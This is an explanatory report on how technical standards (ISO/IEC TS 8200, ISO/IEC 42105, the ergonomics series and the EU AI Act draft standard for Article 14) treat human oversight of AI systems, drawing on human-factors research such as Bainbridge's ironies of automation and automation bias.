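# Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Systems in Technical Standards

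## What human oversight is and how standards are made

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and can intervene in what it does. Legislators and companies rely on it to catch AI systems' errors, and standards bodies have begun to specify what it should involve. A technical standard is a published document of agreed rules or advice for a product or activity. How much a standard on oversight can achieve depends on how well people supervise machines. Human factors, also called ergonomics, studies how people's abilities and limits affect their work with machines. Researchers in this field were arguing about how well people supervise machines decades before anyone wrote a law on AI.

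In a benefits office, an AI system might read each application and recommend granting or refusing it, with no letter sent until a clerk confirms the recommendation. The clerk is the overseer, the person who monitors the system and may intervene. But the screen may show the recommendation without the evidence behind it, or the clerk may have two hundred files to clear by the end of the day, or may have to justify every disagreement in writing but no agreements. The office could then truthfully report that a person approves every decision, while wrong refusals might still go out about as often as the system recommends them. It is difficult to specify what would make the clerk's oversight effective.

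### Three arrangements

The benefits office uses prior approval, so nothing takes effect until a person has validated it. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI listed this arrangement, according to *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025). The White Paper also listed later review, where the output takes effect at once and a person can revise it afterwards, and live monitoring, where a person watches the system run and can correct it or switch it off. It also included limits that designers build in, such as a boundary at which the system must hand the decision to a person.

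Prior approval gives the clerk the most control over each case but takes the most time per case, so pressure to hurry badly weakens it. Later review takes less time if the reviewer checks only a sample, but it helps only where someone can still undo the decision, which is possible with a wrongly refused benefit but not with a collision. Live monitoring suits machines that act continuously, such as vehicles and chemical plants, but it requires a person to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Oversight is only one safeguard among several. As Griesel and Matschak read it, the expert group whose guidelines the Commission adopted in the White Paper thought that intensive testing could make up for a shortfall in human supervision.

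### When oversight is effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to do this, and that these four conditions are together sufficient.

Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot might need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough for the admissions officer to be able to disregard the output and report the problem to the supplier. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the workplace ignores by default, does not give the overseer causal power.

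Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. The overseer does not need to know everything, but a clerk who sees only the system's recommendation knows too little.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. If supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues consider the oversight ineffective, regardless of the equipment used.

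An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to do the job. Their most extreme example is a racist who supervises an admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A more common problem is a conflict of roles, as when a personnel manager must guard against unfair rankings but also invite only the best-ranked candidates.

Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder these conditions, without claiming that the list is complete. Five concern the system's technical design, such as intervention options and understandable outputs. In their overview, these five affect causal power and epistemic access but not self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on training, workload, motivation and how the employer has set up the job. A standard that covers only the manufacturer would therefore leave out half of the definition. *Design Considerations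 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that drew on workshops and job design research, puts more weight on how designers can influence these two conditions. It suggests that a stimulating task and some autonomy should make attention and good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop a person with bad intentions.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. This implies that an office cannot fairly blame a clerk whom it has denied any of the three. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) is consistent with this idea. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These findings are self-reports, so they don't show whether a meaningful choice would have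 prevented more crashes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision goes wrong. It concerns process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Its argument is roughly that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hard ones. Above all, they must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

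Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but automation removes the practice that maintains it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall what they use often and learn what works only by trying it and seeing the result. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less heavily loaded than average. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

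A person who takes over also needs what human factors researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This takes time to build, so an operator who has to act at once must rely on minimal information. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take control, to get a feel for the process.

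A person whose only job is to watch the system and call for help is subject to the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events as monitoring goes on. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms must do the monitoring, but asked who would notice when the alarms failed. Finally, she argued that because a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The person monitoring it can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that person's judgement is.

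As remedies, she proposed automatic shutdown where stopping the process is simple and cheap, and a short period of hands-on control for operators in each shift, or simulator practice if that isn't possible. For failures that unfold within seconds, she recommended relying on an automatic response. If no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she said the plant should not be built. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

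Bainbridge's paper is an argument with little data of its own, and not all of it applies to the benefits office. The half-hour limit concerns a display on which almost nothing happens, while the clerk has a steady stream of files. The loss of practice applies much better, because a clerk who has not assessed an application from scratch in three years is poorly placed to recognise a bad assessment. Three decades after Bainbridge, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, considered the argument relevant enough to look for persisting ironies in case studies from three domains. However, Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch the errors of automated systems, and others suggesting that training on deliberately faulty outputs makes people better at it.

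### Automation bias and how to count errors

Even alert overseers can show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychological work, note that this is most likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for overseers to direct their attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit becomes what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Having overseers reach a judgement before they see the system's output might counter part of this, but a related technique, forcing people to think a case through first, makes them like the system less. The size of the bias in hospitals, hiring and public offices is an empirical question.

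Measuring an overseer's performance requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the overseer wrongly rejects. Suppose the benefits system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the clerk reverses 30 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The hit rate is 30/50, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 95/950, or 10%. Even at these rates, the office sends out 115 errors, 20 that the clerk missed and 95 that the clerk introduced, compared with 50 if it had used the system alone.

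Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Neither number is useful without the other, since a clerk who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Simple accuracy is also misleading, because a clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it is right 95% of the time.

### How a standard comes about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) make most of the international standards relevant to human oversight of AI. Their members are national bodies, such as DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, agreed in April 2023 to put a proposal for guidance on human oversight to a vote (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The project is now numbered ISO/IEC 42105.

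National bodies that take an active part in a committee are its participating members. ISO/IEC (2026) lay down the route from idea to standard in the current edition of their *Directives, Part 1*:

| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts. |
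| Preparatory | Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text. |
| Committee | Committee draft | Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the chair judges whether there is consensus. |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks. |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote over 6 weeks, with no further technical changes. |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office publishes the text. |

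ISO describes the people who write the draft as independent experts, not national delegates. Countries then comment and vote on the draft. A draft passes at both the enquiry and the approval stage if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical reasons. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical change skips the approval ballot.

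In standards work, consensus means that no important interest sustains its opposition on substantial issues after an effort to reconcile the views. It does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. A project lapses if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though it can be extended once by up to a year. A committee draft is a text on which countries have so far only commented, and its wording can still change considerably.

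### Requirements and guidance

A standard can contain both requirements and recommendations, and *Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021), the ISO and IEC drafting rules, sets the wording for each. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to conform must meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, which suggests a suitable course but allows others, so a company can ignore it and still conform to the standard.

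The rules also require every requirement to be objectively verifiable, so drafters may not write phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Sterz and colleagues, however, define their four conditions for oversight with the words "sufficient" and "fitting". They defend this vagueness as essential because overseeing a factory robot takes different things from overseeing an admissions tool. As written, the conditions could go into guidance but hardly into a requirement.

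A drafter who wants to write a "shall" requirement for oversight has to specify something an inspector can check. ISO/IEC prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design. In their example, a standard should require a table to pass tests of strength and stability, whatever the number and material of its legs. For oversight, a design requirement might be that the system has a working stop control. A performance requirement might be that the overseer catches a minimum share of the errors planted in a test set, at a stated false-alarm rate. The performance requirement is much closer to what people want from an overseer, but it is also more expensive, and ISO/IEC warn that specifying performance can lead to long and costly testing. It is hard to imagine any test of whether an overseer has fitting intentions.

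Keeping a log does not show that an overseer is paying attention, because, as Bainbridge had already pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is still tempting for a standard to require things like logs because they are easy to verify, and an inspector can confirm in minutes that an overseer keeps one.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal effect

According to the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it, but a law or contract can create that obligation by referring to it. For example, a hospital buying a diagnostic system can write a standard into the purchase agreement, and the supplier must then conform to it. International Standards also have a special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade.

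In the European Union, a harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it have to show by other means that they meet the law, which is a strong reason to use it. European drafters are preparing a harmonised standard for Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

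The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the harmonised standard addresses. If a standard required a stop control but did not address the overseer's workload, a manufacturer who followed it would gain the presumption for the stop control, but the standard would do nothing to reduce the workload of a clerk with two hundred files to review.

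## The ISO/IEC guidance on human oversight and related work on human factors

International work on human oversight of AI builds on the narrower subject of controllability, the property of a system that lets a person or another system intervene in its functioning. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, covered it in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024). This is a Technical Specification (TS), which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still developing or lacks the support needed for an International Standard.

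The full text of TS 8200 is for sale. A free sample of its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), contains the introduction, the scope and 22 definitions, but only the headings of the later clauses. The definitions are detailed enough to show how the model works, though ISO and IEC may have changed some wording before publication in April 2024.

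### How TS 8200 describes control

TS 8200 takes its idea of control from engineering, where a controller monitors a system's output, compares it with the expected output and corrects the system when the two differ. The controller may be an authorised person or "another external agent". ISO/IEC deliberately leave this open, so a program that shuts down another program would count as a controller.

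Suppose a remote operator can take over a delivery robot driving along a pavement. The operator first has to observe the robot's state, which is a stage of its operation, such as driving or waiting. Internal parameters, such as the robot's estimate of its position, and observable characteristics, such as its speed, represent the state. A state is stable if these parameters and characteristics stay within a set tolerance for a specified period. It is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A robot stopped on a tram line is in a stable but unsafe state. ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe, so an operator whose video feed freezes should presumably treat the robot's state as unsafe.

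Next, control has to pass to the operator. The robot has control points, the parts of its interface where a controller can act on it. These can be software functions, physical switches or components that receive signals. ISO/IEC use the term "span of control" for the subset of control points available for a specific purpose. The operator's span might include the steering and the brakes but not the lock on the parcel compartment. In a transfer of control, one controller releases the control points and another takes them over, possibly with confirmation that the handover has happened.

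A transfer of control does not include its use, so the operator can hold every control point on the robot and do nothing with them. This matters for human oversight because a handover can work without any technical fault while the person receiving control does not know what to do.

When the operator does intervene, the robot moves from one state to another, ideally to a safe one. Intervening uses resources such as time and energy, and it can affect the surroundings. If the robot brakes hard on a busy pavement, the person walking behind may fall over it. According to ISO/IEC, such a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, although their own drafting rules keep words like "reasonable" out of requirements.

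If the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and the handover takes 4 seconds, it travels 6 metres before the operator can act. If the operator then needs 10 seconds to understand the scene, the robot travels 21 metres in total before the operator can make an informed decision. The definitions cover the handover and count time as a cost of control, but none of the 22 mentions the time a person needs to gain situation awareness. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in a quarter of an hour early because they needed that time.

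ISO/IEC hold that the effectiveness of control can be tested, and TS 8200 has a clause on verification and validation. In systems engineering, verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in practice. For the robot, verification might measure whether a stop command takes effect within half a second in a thousand trials. Validation might give real operators a series of difficult street scenes and count how often they bring the robot to a safe state. The clause's headings include functional testing, non-functional testing and "retrospective validation", but they don't indicate whether any of the tests involves a human controller.

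Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The TS 8200 model covers causal power thoroughly and epistemic access in part, since the controller can observe the system's state. The last two are properties of a person, and it is hard to see where they would fit in a model whose controller may be a program.

### The guidance on human oversight

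ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), concerns human controllers. It extends TS 8200 and covers "human control and monitoring of AI systems", which it equates with human oversight. It applies to all types of organisations and throughout an AI system's life cycle. Its stated scope is the same in the committee draft of December 2024 and the enquiry draft of November 2025.

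"Throughout the life cycle" may be the most valuable phrase because it makes the scope wide enough to include both early and later decisions. A manufacturer decides early on where to put the control points, but the benefits office decides years later how many files its clerk must review in a day, so 42105 could address the conditions that depend on the employer. However, the public description mentions neither workload nor training. The German standards body DIN sells the ISO/IEC enquiry draft, with prices starting at 74.40 euros.

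SC 42 had the subject in view before the project existed. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2023) listed "oversight of AI systems" among the extensions of existing work. The project then went through these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 August 2023 | Project begins |
| October 2024 | Working group expects a committee draft soon |
| 20 December 2024 | Committee draft ballot opens |
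| 24 November 2025 | Enquiry ballot opens for 12 weeks |
| 16 February 2026 | Public enquiry period ends in Germany |

The October 2024 entry comes from a working group report published by BIS, the Indian standards body.

The publication of ISO/IEC 42105 is unconfirmed. A catalogue entry of June 2026 described it as under publication, which comes before "published" in ISO's numbered stages. DIN's project page still listed it as a draft on 31 May 2026. On 5 June, the British catalogue contained only the version for public comment, BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The DIN and British entries are now four months old, and the standard may have come out since.

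The project's normal 36-month time limit ended in August 2026. By then the project should have reached the approval stage or obtained an extension, which is some evidence that it has moved on. Anyone who wants to cite 42105 in a contract should still check which version exists, because the final text may differ from the one countries voted on.

### What follows from its being guidance

The title and scope of 42105 both describe it as guidance. If the final text is also written as guidance, it will contain recommendations but no requirements, even though it will be an International Standard. A company could then follow it but could not claim conformity or be certified against it.

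For example, suppose that 42105 recommends matching an overseer's workload to the difficulty of the cases. The benefits office could keep giving its clerk two hundred files a day without violating the standard. A claimant's lawyer might later ask why the office ignored international advice, but that is a much weaker incentive to follow the recommendation than the risk of losing a certificate would be.

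A hospital could give specific recommendations in 42105 more force by writing them into a supply contract. It would have to make sure each one was precise enough to check, because drafters have less reason to be precise about recommendations ("should") than about requirements ("shall").

Guidance has an advantage in human oversight because it can address an overseer's boredom or motivation, which are hard to cover in a verifiable requirement.

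TS 8200 is harder to classify. One of its headings is "Requirements on controllability of AI systems", but in the introduction ISO/IEC call it primarily guidance for design and use. CEN/CENELEC's *Human Oversight*, the draft European standard for Article 14 of the AI Act, contains both requirements and guidance.

### Whether there is a standard on "human factors in oversight"

No public ISO/IEC project appears to have the title "human factors in oversight", and the lists of new proposals don't suggest that one is about to start. The only SC 42 proposal in the July 2026 list (ISO, 2026) is a framework for describing AI systems as objects of conformity assessment (checking whether something meets specified requirements).

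Someone who refers to ISO/IEC work on human factors in oversight probably means 42105, a joint ISO and IEC project and the only project here with human oversight in its title. This reading is only more likely than not, because the phrase could also loosely describe SC 42's work on human-machine teaming. The phrase fits the subject of the ergonomics project ISO 9241-812 at least as well, but that is an ISO project without IEC.

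The uncertainty about the name matters less than the fact that the human factors work is spread across several projects.

### Human-machine teaming

SC 42's trustworthiness group is drafting 42105, while its group on use cases and applications works on human-machine teaming. *Framework for human-machine teaming* (ISO/IEC 25589, 2024) describes teaming as integrating human interaction with machine intelligence so that people and machines can solve problems and complete tasks. The vote on the proposal opened in November 2024. The proposed scope includes terms, technical characteristics, design principles, and guidance on developing and applying AI in such teams.

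Teaming overlaps with oversight, but the two have different aims. A team succeeds when it completes its task, whereas an overseer must sometimes stop the task. A clerk who immediately accepts every recommendation speeds up the team but provides no useful oversight. Design principles for teaming could help the clerk understand the system and share work with it sensibly. Unless the drafters keep oversight in mind, however, those principles could also lead designers to treat disagreement as friction to remove.

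The same working group is preparing TR 42109, a Technical Report on teaming. Technical Reports provide information and don't set requirements, so this one will not require anyone to change how overseers work.

ISO/IEC 25880, *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, looks more promising. Its scope includes requirements for how organisations implement teaming when they operate an AI system, and it applies to those who use AI applications as well as those who develop them. A "shall" in this standard could therefore apply to the benefits office itself. For instance, it might require the office to set a maximum caseload based on a trial with its own clerks and to keep the results, and an auditor could check that the office had done so.

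It is not known whether 25880 will contain anything of the kind. ISO registered the project in June 2026, and if it takes the full 36 months, it will not reach the approval stage until mid-2029. The scope refers to teaming, not oversight, so drafters could write requirements for cooperation without mentioning how often a person catches an error.

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025), the use cases group intends to propose further teaming projects within 12 months. Within 36 months, it plans to identify possible projects on teaming and AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions of their own.

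### The ergonomics committee

ISO had a committee on ergonomics long before it had one on AI. That committee's Subcommittee 4, ISO/TC 159/SC 4, covers how people interact with systems and writes the ISO 9241 series. ISO/TC 159/SC 4 (2022) listed working groups on human-centred design and on control centres, where people have supervised automation for decades.

The subcommittee's main document on the subject so far is ISO's *Robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems* (2020), a 51-page Technical Report (9241-810). It covers robots, autonomous vehicles, smart buildings, software agents, and systems that tailor adverts to a user. ISO deliberately gave it a broader scope than earlier research on the automation of control tasks. This breadth makes it a good survey but limits its depth, and supervision is only one of many ways people interact with the systems it covers.

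The report identifies risks and priorities for standardisation but not remedies. In the introduction, ISO said such a report was urgently needed and added, "Solutions will be the subject of future standards." The longest annex lists changes that existing ergonomics standards would need, which suggests that the subcommittee expected to revise much of its existing work.

In *Evolution of Human Factors standards*, a presentation he gave as chair of the subcommittee, Earthy divided the issues into six categories and suggested where the rules on each might go. For direct interaction between a person and a system, he listed the situations to prevent, acceptable latency, and authority to decide or override. He suggested covering these in a performance standard, "possibly mandated", which he compared to rules on competence.

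A performance standard on latency and override would come much closer to setting a level for oversight than anything in the public scopes of the SC 42 projects. It would also suit the ISO/IEC preference for performance requirements. However, Earthy's proposal is one row in a table on a slide, not a decision of the subcommittee. He also wanted most of the other rules elsewhere, with organisational issues covered by sector codes and standards of practice, and effects on individual people covered by regulation.

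The follow-up to 9241-810, numbered 9241-812, began on 20 February 2024 as ISO's *Guidance on "the ergonomics of" intelligent systems*. The working group on human-centred design is responsible for it. ISO has since renamed it *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), and it had completed the comment stage for committee drafts by 31 August 2025.

Its scope covers ergonomic issues and guidance for developing and using intelligent systems, and it opens with the same list of systems as 9241-810. Unless the drafters add more, the first of the "future standards" that ISO announced in 2020 will therefore offer only advice. That would be an improvement on a list of problems, particularly for designers who know little about ergonomics, but it would not give an inspector a number to check.

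### Who would have to supply what

| Document | Committee | Content | Last confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 | SC 42 | Framework for controllability | Published April 2024 |
| 42105 | SC 42 | Guidance on human oversight | Enquiry, from November 2025 |
| TR 42109 | SC 42 | Report on teaming | In preparation, September 2025 |
| 25589 | SC 42 | Framework for teaming | In preparation, September 2025 |
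| 25880 | SC 42 | Requirements and guidance on teaming for organisations | Registered June 2026 |
| TR 9241-810 | Ergonomics | Issues and priorities | Published September 2020 |
| 9241-812 | Ergonomics | Guidance on AI systems | Committee draft, August 2025 |

Neither committee could, on its own, write a good performance requirement for oversight. For the planted-error test described earlier, SC 42 would have to explain how to plant errors like those AI systems make. If the planted errors were obvious, such as an applicant aged 300, a careless clerk would pass. SC 42 would also have to specify what the system shows the clerk and what the clerk can do about a suspect recommendation.

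The ergonomics committee would have to specify a realistic session length and workload for the test, and enough participants with the right experience. A clerk who knows a test is under way may do far better in a twenty-minute session than on an ordinary afternoon with a full caseload. The committee can draw on its own standards on mental workload, control centres and human-centred design, which Earthy listed among those relevant to autonomous systems.

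Somebody would still have to choose the minimum hit rate and the maximum false-alarm rate. The choice depends on how bad it is to wrongly refuse a benefit compared with wrongly paying one, which is as much a political question as a technical one. An international committee could reasonably provide the method and leave the thresholds to a legislator or a sector body.

There is little public sign that SC 42 and the ergonomics committee are working on this together. The 2025 plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1 describes joint working groups on software testing, health informatics, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and financial systems. It also mentions possible joint work with the cinematography committee, but its examples don't include the ergonomics committee. SC 42 has more than 85 liaisons and the plan doesn't list them all, so the two may well exchange drafts, though a liaison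 involves much less collaboration than a joint group that writes a text together.

SC 42's workload has also grown, from 29 active projects in its 2022 plan to 61 in its 2025 plan, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 named balancing new projects with timely completion as a challenge. Some of the newest proposals concern checking AI systems, including one in a February 2026 list on conformity assessment for the functional correctness of an AI system (ISO, 2026). A correct system makes oversight easier, but the benefits office also needs to know how often errors get past both the system and the clerk, and testing the system alone doesn't show this.

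### Organisational duties in ISO/IEC 42001 and 38507

ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, and companies can be certified against it. It is a management system standard, so it covers the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its development or use of AI. SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of its European adoption, which came out in May 2026. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems.

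ISO/IEC 38507 gives an organisation's governing body, such as a board of directors, guidance on governing the use of AI. SC 42 and the IT governance committee prepared it in a joint group that disbanded in April 2022. Under ISO/IEC 38507, a board should consider who is accountable for the organisation's use of AI, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires managers to build that accountability into a system that an auditor can examine.

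This helps human oversight because it makes it harder for everyone to assume someone else is watching. If the benefits office has to assign the job, it should at least be possible to find out whether the responsible manager knows about the two hundred files. An auditor can ask for the clerk's training record and evidence that the office reviews complaints.

The public descriptions of 42001 and 38507 do not mention a minimum hit rate, a maximum false-alarm rate or any other level of human performance. The clauses themselves probably do not either, because both standards are meant for organisations of every kind, and a bank could hardly use the same threshold as a hospital. Management system standards generally let an organisation set its own objectives and then require it to work towards them.

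The office in the earlier example, whose clerk more than doubled the number of errors, could probably still obtain a certificate if it had assigned the work and followed its own procedures. If it had committed to a hit rate of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, the auditor could ask to see the measurements and ask what the office did when the clerk fell short. But the office would have chosen those targets itself, and it could have chosen less demanding ones or none.

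## The European draft standard for Article 14 of the AI Act

The advice in ISO/IEC 42105 is voluntary, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. European standards bodies are writing prEN 18229-3 to show companies how to fulfil that duty ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). High-risk systems include the benefits system in the earlier examples and software that screens job applicants. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

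### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14(1) requires the provider (the party that places the system on the market) to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The Act does not define "effectively", so the people who write the standard have to work out what it means, as Sterz and colleagues tried to do with their four conditions.

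Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, leave them to the deployer (the party that uses the system under its own authority), or do both. In the benefits example, the provider could build a screen that shows the evidence beside each recommendation, but only the office could cap the clerk's daily caseload. The provider still has to identify the cap as an oversight measure before selling the system, so telling customers to "supervise carefully" should not be enough.

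Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

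Paragraph 5 adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification.

Griesel and Matschak consider proportionality the decisive criterion in the negotiations over these duties. They also note that companies buy such systems largely because a machine that decides by itself saves money, and that it is unclear how a provider can reconcile this with intensive supervision.

"Enable" is also a fairly weak requirement, since a clerk could have all five abilities and never use them. The list mostly covers causal power and epistemic access, and largely leaves self-control and fitting intentions to the employer.

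*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the employer's duties under Article 26. As the deployer, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, use the system according to its instructions, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Authority matters because a clerk whose manager reverses every disagreement with the system has no real option to disagree. But Article 26 doesn't mention caseloads, so an office could train its clerk well, give her full authority and still assign her two hundred files a day.

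The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, softens a related duty. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but they must now take measures to support it instead. The separate duty to appoint competent overseers is more demanding but applies only to high-risk systems.

### The Commission's request and the history of the draft

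In May 2023, a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for AI standards. On oversight, it asked for both kinds of measure in Article 14(3), those the provider builds into the system and those it leaves to the deployer. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, refers to a newer version of the request from 2025. The draft oversight standard ends with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, showing which requirements the presumption of conformity would cover.

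CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, first put oversight into Part 1 of its "AI trustworthiness framework", together with logging and transparency. A comment period on that version closed in November 2024, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. ETUC reports that the drafters revised the draft in December 2025, discussed the remaining requests for reconsideration on 7 and 9 January 2026, and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. On 18 February, VDE still expected Part 1 to cover oversight.

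The committee then split the text. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the Serbian institute registered a new Part 3, "Transparency and human oversight", on 11 March. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1 covered only logging when it went to enquiry on 28 May. By the end of July, the title of Part 3 no longer included transparency either. The catalogues list no reason for these changes, but a separate part lets countries vote on oversight without having to accept or reject the logging rules.

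CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a companion draft from May, still refers to Part 1 by the title it had before the split. A provider who followed that reference to find the rules on oversight would arrive at a document about logging. The committee can easily correct the reference, but the error shows how much the oversight draft depends on other drafts that are also changing.

### The vote and the next step

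BSI published the British draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for public comment on 30 July. DIN published the German draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, and the German enquiry ran until 7 October. These national consultations feed into a European vote. Countries have 12 weeks to vote, according to adamleonsmith's explanation of the process for an earlier draft in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. If the 12 weeks began on the British publication date, voting would have closed around 22 October 2026. No result appears to be public.

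CEN and CENELEC said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that AI standards could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, skipping the second ballot, called the Formal Vote. They would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they do this for Part 3, the first published version will be much the same as the July draft. A country that liked the draft overall but found its treatment of overload too weak would have to vote against it or wait for the revision.

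The draft could also fail. JTC 21's quality management standard, prEN 18286, failed its vote in January 2026, on both the number of countries in favour and the vote weighted by population. It drew 1,288 comments, and the committee revised it. WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) gives July as its publication date. By November, the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal, making it the first AI Act standard cited there, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

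Publication took about six months after the failed vote, and citation took up to four more. If Part 3 failed its vote in late October and took as long, the Commission would cite it around August 2027. WITNESS reports that the remaining standards should arrive by early 2027, which seems optimistic unless the enquiries go smoothly.

### When the duties apply

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Late standards and delays in setting up national authorities were among the main reasons the European Parliament and Council postponed them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The postponement covers Articles 14 and 26.

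The Commission must write matching requirements into the separate rules for machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act, so Part 3 could matter for the factory robot too.

Systems already on the market are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. For example, a provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a screening system in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting them. Unfortunately, giving overseers a much better display might count as a significant change and trigger all the other duties.

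### What the contents list shows

DIN sells the draft from 105.20 euros. Its free contents list gives only the headings, which show the subjects covered but not the requirements. According to the scope published by BSI, the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Even the clause on measures left to deployers is about how providers specify those measures.

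The main clause takes up about 13 of the draft's 29 pages and starts from risk management. Its headings cover risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, the choice of measures, overload and conflict, and the review of who oversees the system. The heading on overload is encouraging, since the public descriptions of the ISO/IEC guidance don't mention workload.

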